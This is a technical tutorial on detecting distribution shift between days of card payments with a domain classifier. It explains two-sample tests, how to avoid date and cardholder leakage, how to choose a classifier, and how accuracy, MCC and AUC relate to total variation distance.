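# Measuring distribution change between days with a classifier: two-sample tests and classification accuracy as a distance

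## Why compare days, and the idea of asking a classifier

Two batches of records can share the same format but follow different distributions, with some kinds of record more common in one batch than in the other. One way to check is to mix the batches, label each record with the batch it came from, and train a classifier (a program that learns from examples to sort records into categories) to guess the label. If it guesses well on records it was not trained on, the batches differ. Card payments, with one batch per day, are a convenient example because people shop differently on different days, and anyone who runs a fraud model has a practical reason to know whether the payments have changed.

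Suppose a payment company's fraud model learned from last month's payments and now rates today's. Checking its verdicts requires labels that mark each payment as fraudulent or genuine, and these arrive late. In the working system described in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017), investigators phone the cardholders behind a small number of suspicious payments, some cardholders dispute a payment after reading their statement, and any payment that nobody has disputed after a set number of days counts as genuine by default. Most labels therefore take several days or even a month to arrive. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (Lucas, Portier and colleagues, 2019), which used the classifier method to compare 92 days of Belgian card payments, puts the delay at about a week. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation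 in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives a range of 30 to 180 days.

The model's owner wants to know today whether the payments have changed. The features of each payment (the amount, merchant type, cardholder's age, and PIN or contactless) are already in the database, and only the fraud labels are missing.

### Three kinds of shift

Write *x* for the features of a payment and *y* for the target, which is 1 for a fraud and 0 for a genuine payment. The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

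P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y* | *x*) × P(*x*)

P(*x*) describes how common each kind of payment is, and P(*y* | *x*) describes how often that kind of payment is fraudulent. Either factor can change.

- **Dataset shift** is any change in the joint distribution between two datasets. If holiday shopping alters the mix of payments while a new kind of fraud spreads, that is dataset shift, and so is either change without the other.
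- **Covariate shift** is a change in P(*x*), the distribution of the features. Lucas and Jurgovsky (2020), in *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning*, give the example of customers whose buying habits follow the seasons while fraudsters stick to their old methods.
- **Concept shift** is a change in P(*y* | *x*). Suppose fraudsters move from electronics shops to supermarkets and imitate ordinary purchases so closely that the overall mix of payments stays the same. A supermarket payment is now riskier than it was, although supermarket payments are no more common.

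Authors disagree about the meaning of covariate shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected contradictory definitions and proposed a strict one, under which P(*x*) changes and P(*y* | *x*) does not. Lucas, Portier and colleagues use the term for any change in P(*x*), whether or not P(*y* | *x*) changes too. The looser sense suits a comparison made before labels are available, because nobody can check whether P(*y* | *x*) has changed without them.

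A domain classifier guesses which of two datasets a record came from, and the changes it can detect depend on its inputs. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, train one on the features to measure covariate shift, one on the features and target together to measure overall dataset shift, and one on the target alone to measure changes in how often each target value occurs. The owner of the fraud model has no recent targets, so they can train only the first of these, which detects only covariate shift.

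In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) introduced artificial changes into a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions and ran a set of monitors that work without labels. The monitors detected changes in the features in every time window but never detected concept shift that left P(*x*) unchanged. In the companion study of 1.37 million loans, Solozobov found that pure concept shift did not change the monitors' readings at all. Both results are unsurprising, because a number computed from the features cannot change when the features have not. None of these monitors was a domain classifier, but the same reasoning applies to one. Finding no difference between two days therefore doesn't tell an owner whether the fraudsters have changed their methods.

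### The two-sample problem

The two-sample problem is to decide whether two sets of records come from the same distribution. Here, one day's records come from a distribution P and the other day's from a distribution Q. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that P = Q. A two-sample test computes a single number, the test statistic, from the two sets of records and rejects the null hypothesis when that number is too large to attribute to chance.

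*Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) compares 118 ways to measure how alike two datasets are. It leaves out methods that handle only one feature, which are older and more familiar. For example, the t-test compares two averages, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the shares of payments that fall below each amount.

An analyst could run one of these tests on each feature in turn. That would catch a rise in the average amount, or a drop in the share of contactless payments. It can miss a change in how the features go together. Suppose a shop chain records 1,000 payments on a Monday and 1,000 on a Sunday:

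| Kind of payment | Monday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Small, contactless | 400 | 250 |
| Small, PIN | 100 | 250 |
| Large, contactless | 100 | 250 |
| Large, PIN | 400 | 250 |

On both days half the payments are small and half are contactless, so a test of the amounts alone or the payment method alone has no difference to detect. But on Monday most small payments are contactless and most large ones use a PIN (the correlation between size and method is 0.6), while on Sunday size and method are unrelated. A rule that uses both features can detect this difference. It guesses "Monday" for small contactless and large PIN payments and "Sunday" for the rest, and is right for 800 of Monday's 1,000 payments and 500 of Sunday's 1,000, or 65% of the total.

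With two features, the analyst could tabulate the pairs, as above, but this quickly stops working as features are added. Ten features with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations, and a day of payments leaves nearly all of them empty. Jerome Friedman notes in *On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing* (2003) that some one-feature tests extend to two or perhaps three features, given enough data, but rapidly lose the ability to detect anything when there are many features.

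### Label, train, score

A classifier can handle many features because it does not have to fill in the whole table. It needs only to find combinations of features that help tell the days apart. The analyst labels each record with its day, shuffles the records, trains a domain classifier on some of them, and counts how often it predicts the day correctly on the rest, the held-out set. If P = Q, the features carry no information about the day, and no classifier can beat chance except by luck. A score well above chance is therefore evidence that P and Q differ.

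A score near chance is weaker evidence that the days are alike than a score well above chance is that they differ. The classifier may have been too crude, or had too few records, to find a difference.

The held-out set is essential because a flexible classifier can memorise its training records and name the day of each one correctly, even if the two days have identical distributions.

Stolte and colleagues trace the use of classification error as a measure of the gap between two distributions back to the 1950s and 1960s. Friedman presented the modern form of the method at a conference on statistics in physics in September 2003, with the extra step of running an ordinary one-feature test on the scores that the trained classifier gave to the two sets of records. Neuroscientists took up the approach, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab named it the classifier two-sample test, or C2ST, in *Revisiting Classifier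 Two-Sample Tests* (2016), where they used the held-out accuracy itself as the test statistic. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that competitors on the data science platform Kaggle use a version called adversarial validation to find features that differ between the training data and the data that decide the ranking. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) applies the method to road tests of self-driving cars.

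### Four ways to score the guesses

Most classifiers produce a number for each record before they produce a guess. Here the number is the estimated probability that the record is from Monday, and the guess is "Monday" if it exceeds 0.5. Suppose the held-out set has twelve records, eight from Monday and four from Sunday, with these numbers:

| True day | Estimated probability of Monday |
|---|---|
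| Monday | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.35 |
| Sunday | 0.75, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20 |

A confusion matrix counts the guesses by true day:

| | Guess: Monday | Guess: Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| True day Monday | 7 | 1 |
| True day Sunday | 2 | 2 |

If we choose Monday as the "positive" class, the four cells contain 7 true positives (TP), 1 false negative (FN), 2 false positives (FP) and 2 true negatives (TN).

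**Accuracy** is the share of all records that the classifier gets right: (7 + 2) / 12 = 0.75. This is only one record better than the 8 / 12, or 0.67, that a classifier would score by ignoring the features and always answering "Monday". *From Imbalance to Evidence* (2026) warns that the larger sample can dominate the overall error rate in this way. When both days have the same number of records, chance is 0.5 and accuracy is easy to interpret. Accuracy is then also directly linked to the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

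**Balanced accuracy** is the fraction of correct guesses for each day, averaged over the two days: (7/8 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.69. A classifier that always answers "Monday" gets every Monday example right and every example from the other day wrong, so it scores 0.5 however many examples each day has.

**The Matthews correlation coefficient** (MCC) is the correlation between the true and the guessed labels. It runs from -1 to 1, with 0 for guessing:

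MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √(product of the confusion matrix's two row totals and two column totals)

In the example, the row totals are 8 and 4 and the column totals are 9 and 3, so the MCC is (7 × 2 − 2 × 1) / √(8 × 4 × 9 × 3) = 12 / 29.4 = 0.41. This does not mean that the classifier got 41% of the records right, and readers used to accuracy can easily take it for a worse result than it is. Lucas, Portier and colleagues used the MCC to compare the Belgian days.

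**AUC** ("area under the curve") uses only the order of the estimated probabilities, not the guesses. It is the chance that a random Monday record has a higher estimated probability than a random Sunday record, with ties counting as half. There are 8 × 4 = 32 pairs of one Monday and one Sunday record. The Sunday record at 0.75 lies below 4 of the Monday records, the ones at 0.55 and 0.40 lie below 7 each, and the one at 0.20 lies below all 8. So 26 pairs are in the right order, and the AUC is 26 / 32 = 0.81.

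The AUC is higher than the balanced accuracy here because 0.5 is a poor threshold for these records. Raising the threshold to 0.58 would correctly classify one more Sunday record without misclassifying any more Monday records, and the AUC would stay the same. The chance level of the AUC is 0.5 even when the two days have different numbers of records, which is why *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* uses it instead of accuracy and doesn't require equal numbers.

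### When is a score more than luck?

Twelve records are far too few to conclude anything from. Even if two days have the same distribution, a classifier will sometimes score well on a small held-out set by luck. Statistical tests account for this with the p-value, the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

Suppose a fair coin flip decides which day each of 20 held-out records comes from, and the classifier names the correct day for 15 of them. If the days do not differ, each guess has a 50% chance of being right, and the probability of 15 or more correct guesses is about 2%, so the p-value is about 0.02. Before looking at the data, the analyst chooses a significance level, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it.

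A test for a difference between two days can make two kinds of error. A type I error, or false alarm, is finding a difference when the days have the same distribution. The significance level caps the probability of this error, so a test at the 0.05 level gives a false alarm in at most one in twenty such comparisons on average. A type II error, or miss, is failing to find a difference that exists. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference.

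The test's power depends heavily on the number of held-out records. In the earlier table, the best rule for telling Monday from Sunday is right 65% of the time. With 20 held-out records, at least 15 guesses must be correct for significance at the 0.05 level, which happens only about a quarter of the time. With 200 records, the test almost always detects the difference.

More data brings a different problem. Friedman observed that null hypotheses are seldom strictly true, so a test with enough data will nearly always reject them. Two days of real card payments are never exactly alike, and with tens of thousands of records from each, a small p-value is almost certain. The score itself, and how far it is above chance, is then more useful than the p-value.

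## Preparing two days of data and training the classifier

A domain classifier will use any difference between two sets of records, including differences unrelated to how people shop. Much of the analyst's work is therefore removing the unrelated differences before training. The procedure for two days of card payments has six steps.

1. Draw the same number of payments at random from each day. The first 25,000 payments of each day would cover only the early hours, and unequal numbers distort some scores. Lucas and colleagues drew 25,000 payments from each Belgian day, and Maia Polo and colleagues drew 20,000 records from each month of a Brazilian credit dataset.
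2. Remove or repair the fields that reveal the date.
3. Label one day 0 and the other 1, and pool the records. Swapping the two numbers changes none of the four scores. From here on, treat both days identically. Rescaling each day's amounts separately, for example, would erase a rise in the average amount.
4. Split the pool into a training set and a held-out set. A larger training set makes a better classifier, and a larger held-out set makes a more precise score. The Belgian and Brazilian studies both held out 20% of the records, while Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, held out half for one of their tests. If some cardholders made several payments, split by cardholder.
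5. Train the classifier, and compare features and settings only within the training set. Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGraph Discrepancy*, trained classifiers to tell real graphs (networks of points and links) from computer-generated ones. They had several sets of features to choose from, picked the best by cross-validation on the training records, and only then used the held-out set. Picking the winner by its held-out score favours whichever candidate got lucky. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a survey of 2,047 benchmark datasets, found that letting labels or test data influence the choice of model raised the AUC by 0.013 to 0.045.
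6. Score the held-out set. Training usually involves some randomness, so a second run on the same records can give a slightly different score. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* therefore reports the mean and standard deviation over repeated training runs.

### Fields that reveal the date

Leakage is information that reaches a model by a route that defeats the purpose of the exercise. Here the purpose is to compare behaviour, and the leak is anything that gives away the date by itself. Each of the following can produce near-perfect accuracy on two days of identical shopping:

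| Field | How it reveals the day | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Full timestamp | It contains the date | Keep only the time of day |
| Day of the week, holiday flag, daily exchange rate | Every payment of the day has the same value | Remove |
| Running transaction number | All numbers on the later day are higher | Remove |
| Days until the card expires | Each card's count drops by one every night | Remove, or round to years |
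| Software version of the terminal | An update came between the two days | Remove |
| Code for a missing value | One file has a blank where the other has -1 | Convert to one code |
| Formatting | One file has "12.5" where the other has "12.50" | Convert to one format |

The expiry countdown can reveal the day of a payment, which is easy to overlook. Suppose all cards expire at the end of a month. On 10 March, cards that expire in March, April or May have 21, 51 or 82 days left. On 11 March, they have 20, 50 or 81. The two days have no values in common, so a classifier can identify the day of every payment by learning the few dozen values that belong to each day.

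*Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (Hendel, 2026) measured the effect of such countdowns by training a classifier to predict which of two records of the same mortgage came first. The AUC was 0.834 with the loan's balance, age and remaining term among the features, but only 0.549, barely above chance, without them. Some timing signals are much less obvious. In intensive care records, a classifier reached an AUC of 0.634 using the number of times staff had taken each measurement in the last six hours, without any of the measured values.

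Analysts can also create leaks. If they replace each missing age with the average age for that day, every filled-in record contains a number that occurs on only one of the days. Features that summarise a cardholder's history are risky too. If the database begins on 1 March, "payments in the last 30 days" will rise throughout March simply because there is more history to count.

Time of day is usually a legitimate feature. A payment at 14:05 could come from either day, and if people shop later on Sundays than on Mondays, that is a real difference in behaviour. But the two files must cover the same hours. If one stops at 18:00, every later payment comes from the other day. The times should also be local, because in universal time the switch to summer time moves all shopping by an hour.

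Strictly speaking, a new code for missing values is also covariate shift. The owner of a fraud model should know about it because it may well make the model's predictions worse. They should report it as a data fault, fix it, and rerun the comparison to find out whether shopping behavior has changed.

### Finding a leak

The usual signs of a leak are a score near 1 and a classifier that relies almost entirely on one feature. Neither proves a leak, since a real change can also be large and affect a single feature. For example, if contactless payment stopped working for a day, a classifier could distinguish that day from another fairly well using only the payment method.

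In *Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems*, Pan, Pham and colleagues at Uber (2020) compared training data with later data and reported AUCs of 98% to 100% for six of seven public datasets, and 49% for the seventh. On Uber's own data, with 309 features describing its riders, the AUC was 100%. Pan and colleagues treat the high scores as evidence of drift, but an AUC of 100% is weak evidence about how much the riders had changed, because a single counter that only goes up is enough to produce it.

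To remedy this, they trained the domain classifier, removed the features it relied on most if the AUC was above a threshold, and repeated the process until the AUC fell below it. This suited their goal of building a prediction model that would keep working on later data. But the procedure is unsuitable for measuring the difference between two days, because it removes real changes along with leaks and will eventually make almost any two days look alike.

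For measurement, the analyst should drop the top feature, retrain, and compare the scores. If the score falls from 0.99 to 0.55, that feature accounted for nearly all of the difference, and the analyst should find out how the database fills that field. If the score hardly changes, there may be a second leak, such as a batch number alongside the transaction number. Training a classifier on the suspect feature alone is another quick check.

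It also helps to compare two days that should be similar, such as two ordinary Tuesdays. With transaction numbers, the classifier can tell the two Tuesdays apart as easily as a Tuesday and a Sunday, but shopping habits should differ less between the Tuesdays.

### Several payments by one cardholder

The split can also cause a leak. Suppose that 1,000 people make four payments each on Monday, and another 1,000 people with the same habits make four each on Sunday. The analyst puts a random 80% of the 8,000 payments in the training set. The probability that a held-out payment has at least one of the same person's other three payments in the training set is about 1 − 0.2³, or more than 99%. If the features identify the cardholder, the classifier can learn which day each person shopped and use that to label the held-out payments. Its accuracy will be close to 1, even though the two groups shop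 in the same way.

Deleting the card number may not prevent this, because age, gender, bank and favourite kinds of shop can together identify a person. Hendel tested how recognisable records are by training a classifier to predict whether two records came from the same source. The AUC was 0.994 for mortgages, even without the countdown fields, and 0.916 for intensive care patients. Filling in missing measurements with the same patient's last recorded value, a common practice, raised the AUC for patients to 0.993.

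Hendel then measured the damage in predicting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection). Filling gaps in this way appeared to improve the AUC by 0.163 when hours from the same patient could fall in both training and test sets, but by only 0.046 when the two sets had separate patients. But sharing students between the sets made almost no difference in records of clicks on a course website, where individuals were harder to recognise. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* found a gap of only about 0.01 in AUC on a dataset of advertising clicks.

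The solution is to split the data by cardholder instead of by payment. The analyst assigns each cardholder at random to the training set or the held-out set and puts all of that person's payments, from both days, in the same set. The classifier then can't recognise anyone in the held-out set from payments it saw in training. In the example above, its score would fall to about 0.5.

Splitting by cardholder has drawbacks. The analyst needs a reliable cardholder identifier and must delete it before training. The sets will not have exactly the planned sizes. Four payments by one person carry less information than four payments by four people, so the score is less certain than it would be if every held-out payment came from a different person.

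The same problem arises with merchants, but separating both merchants and cardholders loses many payments. If 80% of each go to the training side and payments are spread evenly among them, 64% of payments have both parties on the training side, 4% have both on the held-out side, and the analyst must discard the other 32%. Keeping one payment per cardholder is simpler, but it gives frequent shoppers less weight, so it compares the days' customers more than their payments.

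Random sampling from a day with many payments makes repeat cardholders rarer. If the analyst draws 25,000 payments from a day of 500,000, someone who paid three times that day has less than a 1% chance of appearing in the sample more than once. The same person can still appear in both days' samples, so splitting by cardholder remains safer.

### Which classifier to train

Classifiers differ in the changes they can detect and in the data they need:

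| Classifier | Differences it can detect | Data and effort |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Changes in averages and in the shares of categories | Few records, little tuning |
| Random forest | Changes of any shape in single features, and strong changes in combinations | A few hundred records can be enough, little tuning |
| Boosted trees | Much the same as a forest, often including fainter changes | More tuning, and some training records to decide when to stop |
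| Nearest neighbours | Local differences of any kind, if there are few features | Many records, and a sensible distance between them |
| Neural network | Complex combinations, including patterns in images and text | Usually many records and more tuning |

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features, so it would score 50% on the earlier shop chain example, where Monday and Sunday differed only in how payment size and method were paired, unless the analyst added that pairing as a feature. However, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out, simple classifiers need less training data, which leaves more records for the held-out set.

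A random forest trains many decision trees, each on a random selection of records and features, and combines their votes. Each tree splits the records by one feature at a time, such as "amount above 50 euros", so it can handle amounts and merchant categories together without a common scale. Lucas and colleagues chose forests partly for this reason. They used 100 trees and required at least 10 payments in each final group, which limits memorisation. Hediger and colleagues noticed overfitting when their trees grew fully, and stopped splitting groups of fewer than four records.

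A tree splits on one feature at a time, so it easily finds a change in a single feature. A change in how features are related is harder to find, since the first split may bring no improvement. Hediger and colleagues compared their forest test, hypoRF, with kernel tests, which compare how similar records are within each dataset and between the two. They simulated datasets of 300 records with 200 features, and changed the shape of 20 features' distributions while preserving their means and variances. The forest detected the strongest version of this change in almost 40% of runs, while the kernel tests detected it no more often than their false-alarm rate of 5%.

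The kernel tests did better when the dependence between features changed. With 60 features that were independent in one dataset and weakly correlated in the other, MMD, a standard kernel test, had far more power than the forest. The exception was a simulation in which the records formed four clusters and the correlation changed only inside each cluster. There, hypoRF detected the change in 31% of runs and MMD in 5%. These were small simulations with numerical features, and a kernel test on card payments would first need a measure of similarity between types of merchant, such as bakeries and petrol stations. An analyst who suspects a faint change spread over many features should still consider running a kernel test alongside the forest.

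With a forest, the analyst can also avoid the split. Each tree leaves out about a third of the records, so the analyst can score every record using only the trees that did not train on it. Hediger and colleagues found that this "out-of-bag" score gave their test substantially more power. Out-of-bag scoring does not solve the cardholder problem, because a tree that left out one payment may have trained on another by the same person.

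Boosted trees are trained one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) compared how well classifiers could tell real tables from synthetic ones, using eleven datasets and six generators. Tuned boosted trees consistently beat random forests and logistic regression. Boosted trees can also use the fact that a value is missing. Pan and colleagues had to replace missing numbers with zeros for their forests, while their boosted-tree program sent missing values down whichever branch worked best.

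Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested nearest neighbours and neural networks, which are less common choices for tables of payments. Their nearest-neighbour classifier labelled each record by its *k* closest training records, with *k* set to the square root of the training set's size. For the 40,000 training payments in each Belgian comparison, *k* would be 200. Their neural network had a single layer of 20 hidden units. In their experiments, making either classifier more flexible did not improve results significantly.

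The choice of classifier matters more for measuring a difference than for detecting one. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) shows that a weak classifier can support a good test as long as it tends to rank records in the right order. But a weak classifier makes the days look more alike than they are. In *TabDLM* (2026), random forests and boosted trees both distinguished synthetic data from real data better than logistic regression did, for every generator compared. Scores for different pairs of days are therefore comparable only if the analyst uses the same type of classifier, settings and features throughout.

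### Pretrained models

Since 2025, some researchers have used tabular foundation models for this kind of task. The best known is TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. To use it as a domain classifier, the user gives it the labelled training set and the held-out records, and it returns a probability for each held-out record without further training.

Krimmel and colleagues chose TabPFN because it outputs probabilities, runs quickly and needs no tuning. It also detected more of the difference between real and generated graphs than logistic regression did. The lack of tuning would help in a study like the Belgian one, where 92 days make 4,186 pairs and each pair needs its own classifier. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN had a mean score of 0.854 on 49 ordinary classification datasets, against 0.828 for the boosted-tree program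 XGBoost. The advantage is modest, so boosted trees remain a reasonable choice.

Dataset size used to be an obstacle for TabPFN. Its makers' original claim, quoted in the introduction for statisticians *TabPFN* (2025), covered datasets of up to 10,000 records. *Coarse composition suffices* (2026) gave a newer version 65,870 labelled records at once, more than the 40,000 in each Belgian training set. If a day still has too many records, a random sample should be enough. Abdullah (2026), in *Understanding Context Sampling in TabPFN on Small Tabular Datasets*, found that randomly selecting the labelled records worked as well as methods that needed hundreds of times more computation, although the 15 datasets were all small.

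A pretrained encoder can also prepare the inputs by turning an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a classifier can use like any other features. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) passed embeddings of photographs, medical images and online comments to TabPFN and a similar model in a study of harmful shift. A payment company could do the same with the free-text descriptions that merchants attach to payments. The classifier can then detect only the differences that the encoder preserves.

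Embeddings can also contain leaks. Hendel cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which a model for chest X-rays could identify the hospital system that had produced an image. Similarly, if the photographs from each day came from different cameras, a classifier could tell the days apart by camera. The analyst must also use the same encoder version for both days, since an update would change the embeddings even if the merchants' descriptions stayed the same.

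## What the score measures, and whether it is a distance

In the shop chain example, the best rule for telling Monday's payments from Sunday's was right 65% of the time. When both days supply the same number of records, the best possible accuracy is a rescaled total variation distance (TV) between the days. A trained classifier usually falls short of this accuracy, so its score gives a lower bound on the distance.

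### Total variation distance

An event is any set of possible payments, such as "contactless payments under 10 euros". Let P(A) be the probability that a Monday payment belongs to the set A, and Q(A) the probability that a Sunday payment does. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the two probabilities that any event can produce:

TV = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|

Here "sup" means the largest value over all events A (strictly, the smallest number that no event's value exceeds). TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and 1 if some event is certain on one day and impossible on the other.

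In the shop chain, the event with the largest gap is "small and contactless, or large with a PIN". It covers 80% of Monday's payments and 50% of Sunday's, so TV is 0.30. *Guaranteed Deterministic Bounds on the Total Variation Distance between Univariate Mixtures* (2018) gives two other ways to compute TV. One is to add up the absolute differences in probability over all kinds of payment and halve the sum, which gives (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.30. The other is to add up the smaller of the two probabilities for each kind and subtract this overlap from 1. The overlap is 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.70, so TV is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

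TV is also the fraction of one day's payments that would have to change to make the two days match (Michel and Näf, 2020, *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*). To turn Monday's table into Sunday's, 300 of the 1,000 payments would have to change kind.

### From accuracy to distance

A classifier divides all possible payments into a set A, for which it guesses "Monday", and the rest, for which it guesses "Sunday". It is right about a Monday payment with probability P(A) and about a Sunday payment with probability 1 − Q(A). If half the records come from each day, then

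accuracy = ½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ (1 + P(A) − Q(A))

The Bayes classifier is the one with the lowest possible error, given full knowledge of both distributions. To achieve this, it must make P(A) − Q(A) as large as possible, which it does by guessing "Monday" for exactly those payments that are more common on Monday. The largest possible value of P(A) − Q(A) is TV. (The absolute value in the definition makes no difference, because swapping A for all the payments outside it only reverses the sign.) Therefore

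- the best accuracy is (1 + TV) / 2,
- the lowest error is (1 − TV) / 2,
- TV = 2 × best accuracy − 1.

For the shop chain, 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30, as before.

Published definitions conflict because some authors use "variational distance" or "L1 distance" for twice this quantity. Hediger and colleagues define TV with the extra factor of 2 but give the error as (1 − TV) / 2, which is correct when TV runs from 0 to 1. Under their definition, days with nothing in common would have a TV of 2 and an impossible error of −½.

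The identity also holds for continuous features. Suppose the only feature is the logarithm of the payment amount, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 on both days and a mean of 0 on Monday and 1 on Sunday. The best rule labels a payment "Sunday" if this value is above 0.5, the midpoint between the means, and "Monday" otherwise. It is right for 69.15% of each day's payments, so TV is 2 × 0.6915 − 1 = 0.383.

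### Any classifier gives a lower bound

A trained classifier also has a set A for which it guesses "Monday", but this may not be the best set. Its balanced accuracy is the average of P(A) and 1 − Q(A), so

2 × balanced accuracy − 1 = P(A) − Q(A) ≤ TV

This holds for every classifier, however badly trained, and for any class share. A balanced accuracy of 0.60 means the distance between the days is at least 0.20, but it sets no upper limit. For example, logistic regression scored 50% on the shop chain, which gives a lower bound of 0, although the true distance is 0.30.

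Preparing the records can also reduce the distance between the days before training starts. Michel and Näf note that no transformation of the records can increase TV, so dropping a feature, rounding an amount or replacing a description with an embedding either reduces it or leaves it the same. The score is therefore a bound on the distance between the days as the chosen features describe them.

The bound applies to the true balanced accuracy, over all the payments that the two days could have produced. The held-out records only give an estimate, which may be too high by chance, so Michel and Näf subtract a margin based on the standard error. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of the held-out Monday payments and 50% of the Sunday ones. At 95% confidence, the estimate of 0.30 shrinks to a lower bound of about 0.19 with 100 held-out payments from each day, or about 0.285 with 5,000 from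 each day.

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses the bound to check whether two sets of road tests are comparable. If one version of the driving software faced harder traffic than another, comparing their results would be unfair. The researchers first tried the method on artificial data, where they knew the answer. They replaced 10% of one distribution with a narrow bump, so TV could be at most 0.1. A nearest-neighbour classifier reached an accuracy of 0.531, which corresponds to a bound of 0.062, so it detected a good part of the difference but not all of it.

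The real data were about 177,000 short recordings of other vehicles cutting in. An encoder summarised each recording as 64 numbers, and a small neural network served as the domain classifier. The software version was the same throughout, so differences came mainly from the roads and traffic. The network distinguished two weeks in the same region with 53.3% accuracy, and two regions in the same week with 66.5%. Apart from sampling error, the distances were therefore at least about 0.07 and 0.33.

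Accuracy depended on the classifier. Six types, including logistic regression, random forests and nearest neighbours, averaged 54.9% when telling weeks apart and 65.8% when telling regions apart. With every type, the regions came out further apart than the weeks. This ranking is more trustworthy than either number, though a classifier that is good at detecting one kind of change could still rank two pairs wrongly.

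### What the MCC measures

The MCC looks quite different from accuracy, but with equal class shares the two are closely related. Let TPR be the fraction of Monday's records that the classifier gets right, and TNR the fraction of Sunday's. If there are *n* records from each day, the four cells of the confusion matrix are

- TP = *n* × TPR and FN = *n* × (1 − TPR),
- TN = *n* × TNR and FP = *n* × (1 − TNR).

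In the MCC formula, the numerator TP × TN − FP × FN becomes *n*² × (TPR + TNR − 1). Under the square root, the two days' totals are both *n*, and the totals of "Monday" and "Sunday" guesses are *n* × (1 + TPR − TNR) and *n* × (1 − TPR + TNR). The *n*² cancels, leaving

MCC = (TPR + TNR − 1) / √(1 − (TPR − TNR)²)

The numerator of the MCC is 2 × accuracy − 1. If the classifier does equally well on both days, the denominator is 1, so the MCC equals 2 × accuracy − 1. Otherwise the denominator is below 1, which makes the MCC further from zero than 2 × accuracy − 1.

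The MCC can therefore be larger than TV. In the shop chain, the best rule classifies 80% of Monday's payments and 50% of Sunday's correctly, so the MCC is 0.30 / √0.91 = 0.31, while TV is 0.30. The gap can be much wider. Suppose that 10% of Sunday's payments are of a kind that never occurs on Monday, and the other 90% are distributed like Monday's. TV is then 0.10. The best classifier labels the new kind "Sunday" and everything else "Monday", so it classifies all of Monday's payments and 10% of Sunday's correctly. Its MCC is 0.10 / √(1 − 0.81) = 0.23, more than twice the TV.

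For a given accuracy above chance, the MCC is highest when the classifier makes all its mistakes on one day. An MCC of 0.40 can therefore correspond to any accuracy from 0.64 to 0.70. To turn a published MCC into a bound on TV, the reader needs the accuracy on each day. Without it, the reader has to use the low end of the accuracy range, which here gives a bound of 2 × 0.64 − 1 = 0.28. If the classes are unequal in size, the MCC also depends on their shares of the data.

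### What the AUC adds

Accuracy depends on one threshold for guessing "Monday", while the AUC covers all thresholds. The ROC curve plots the fraction of Monday's records labelled "Monday" against the fraction of Sunday's records wrongly labelled "Monday" as the threshold falls. It runs from the bottom left corner of a square to the top right, and follows the diagonal if the classifier guesses at random. The AUC is the area under this curve.

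The best possible score for each record is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that kind of record is on Monday than on Sunday. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (2023) includes a proof that no other score has a higher AUC. For this best score, TV is the greatest vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal, and this limits the area in both directions:

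- The curve never sags below a straight line between two of its points. The area is therefore at least what lies under two straight lines that join the corners to the point with the greatest gap, which is (1 + TV) / 2.
- The curve can't rise more than TV above the diagonal, or leave the square. This rules out a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area is at most 1 − (1 − TV)² / 2.

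For the two normal distributions, with a TV of 0.383, the AUC must lie between 0.691 and 0.810, and is in fact 0.760. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the upper limit as the AUC of the best possible detector, but in this example even the best detector falls below that limit. Shapiro (1999) had already derived upper and lower bounds for the general problem of deciding between two hypotheses, in *Bounds on the area under the ROC curve*.

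Two pairs of days can have the same TV and different AUCs. In the shop chain, TV is 0.30 and the best AUC is 0.65, the lower limit for that TV. Every kind of payment occurs on both days, so no payment identifies its day with certainty. In a hypothetical second pair, 30% of each day's payments are of kinds that never occur on the other day, and the remaining 70% have the same distribution on both. TV is again 0.30, but the best AUC is 0.755, the upper limit. It is higher because the payments at each end of the ranking identify their day with certainty.

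| Pair of days | TV | Best accuracy | MCC | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day has 10% of a new kind | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Shop chain | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Each day has 30% of its own kinds | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 to 0.42 | 0.755 |
| Normal, means 0 and 1 | 0.383 | 0.691 | 0.383 | 0.760 |

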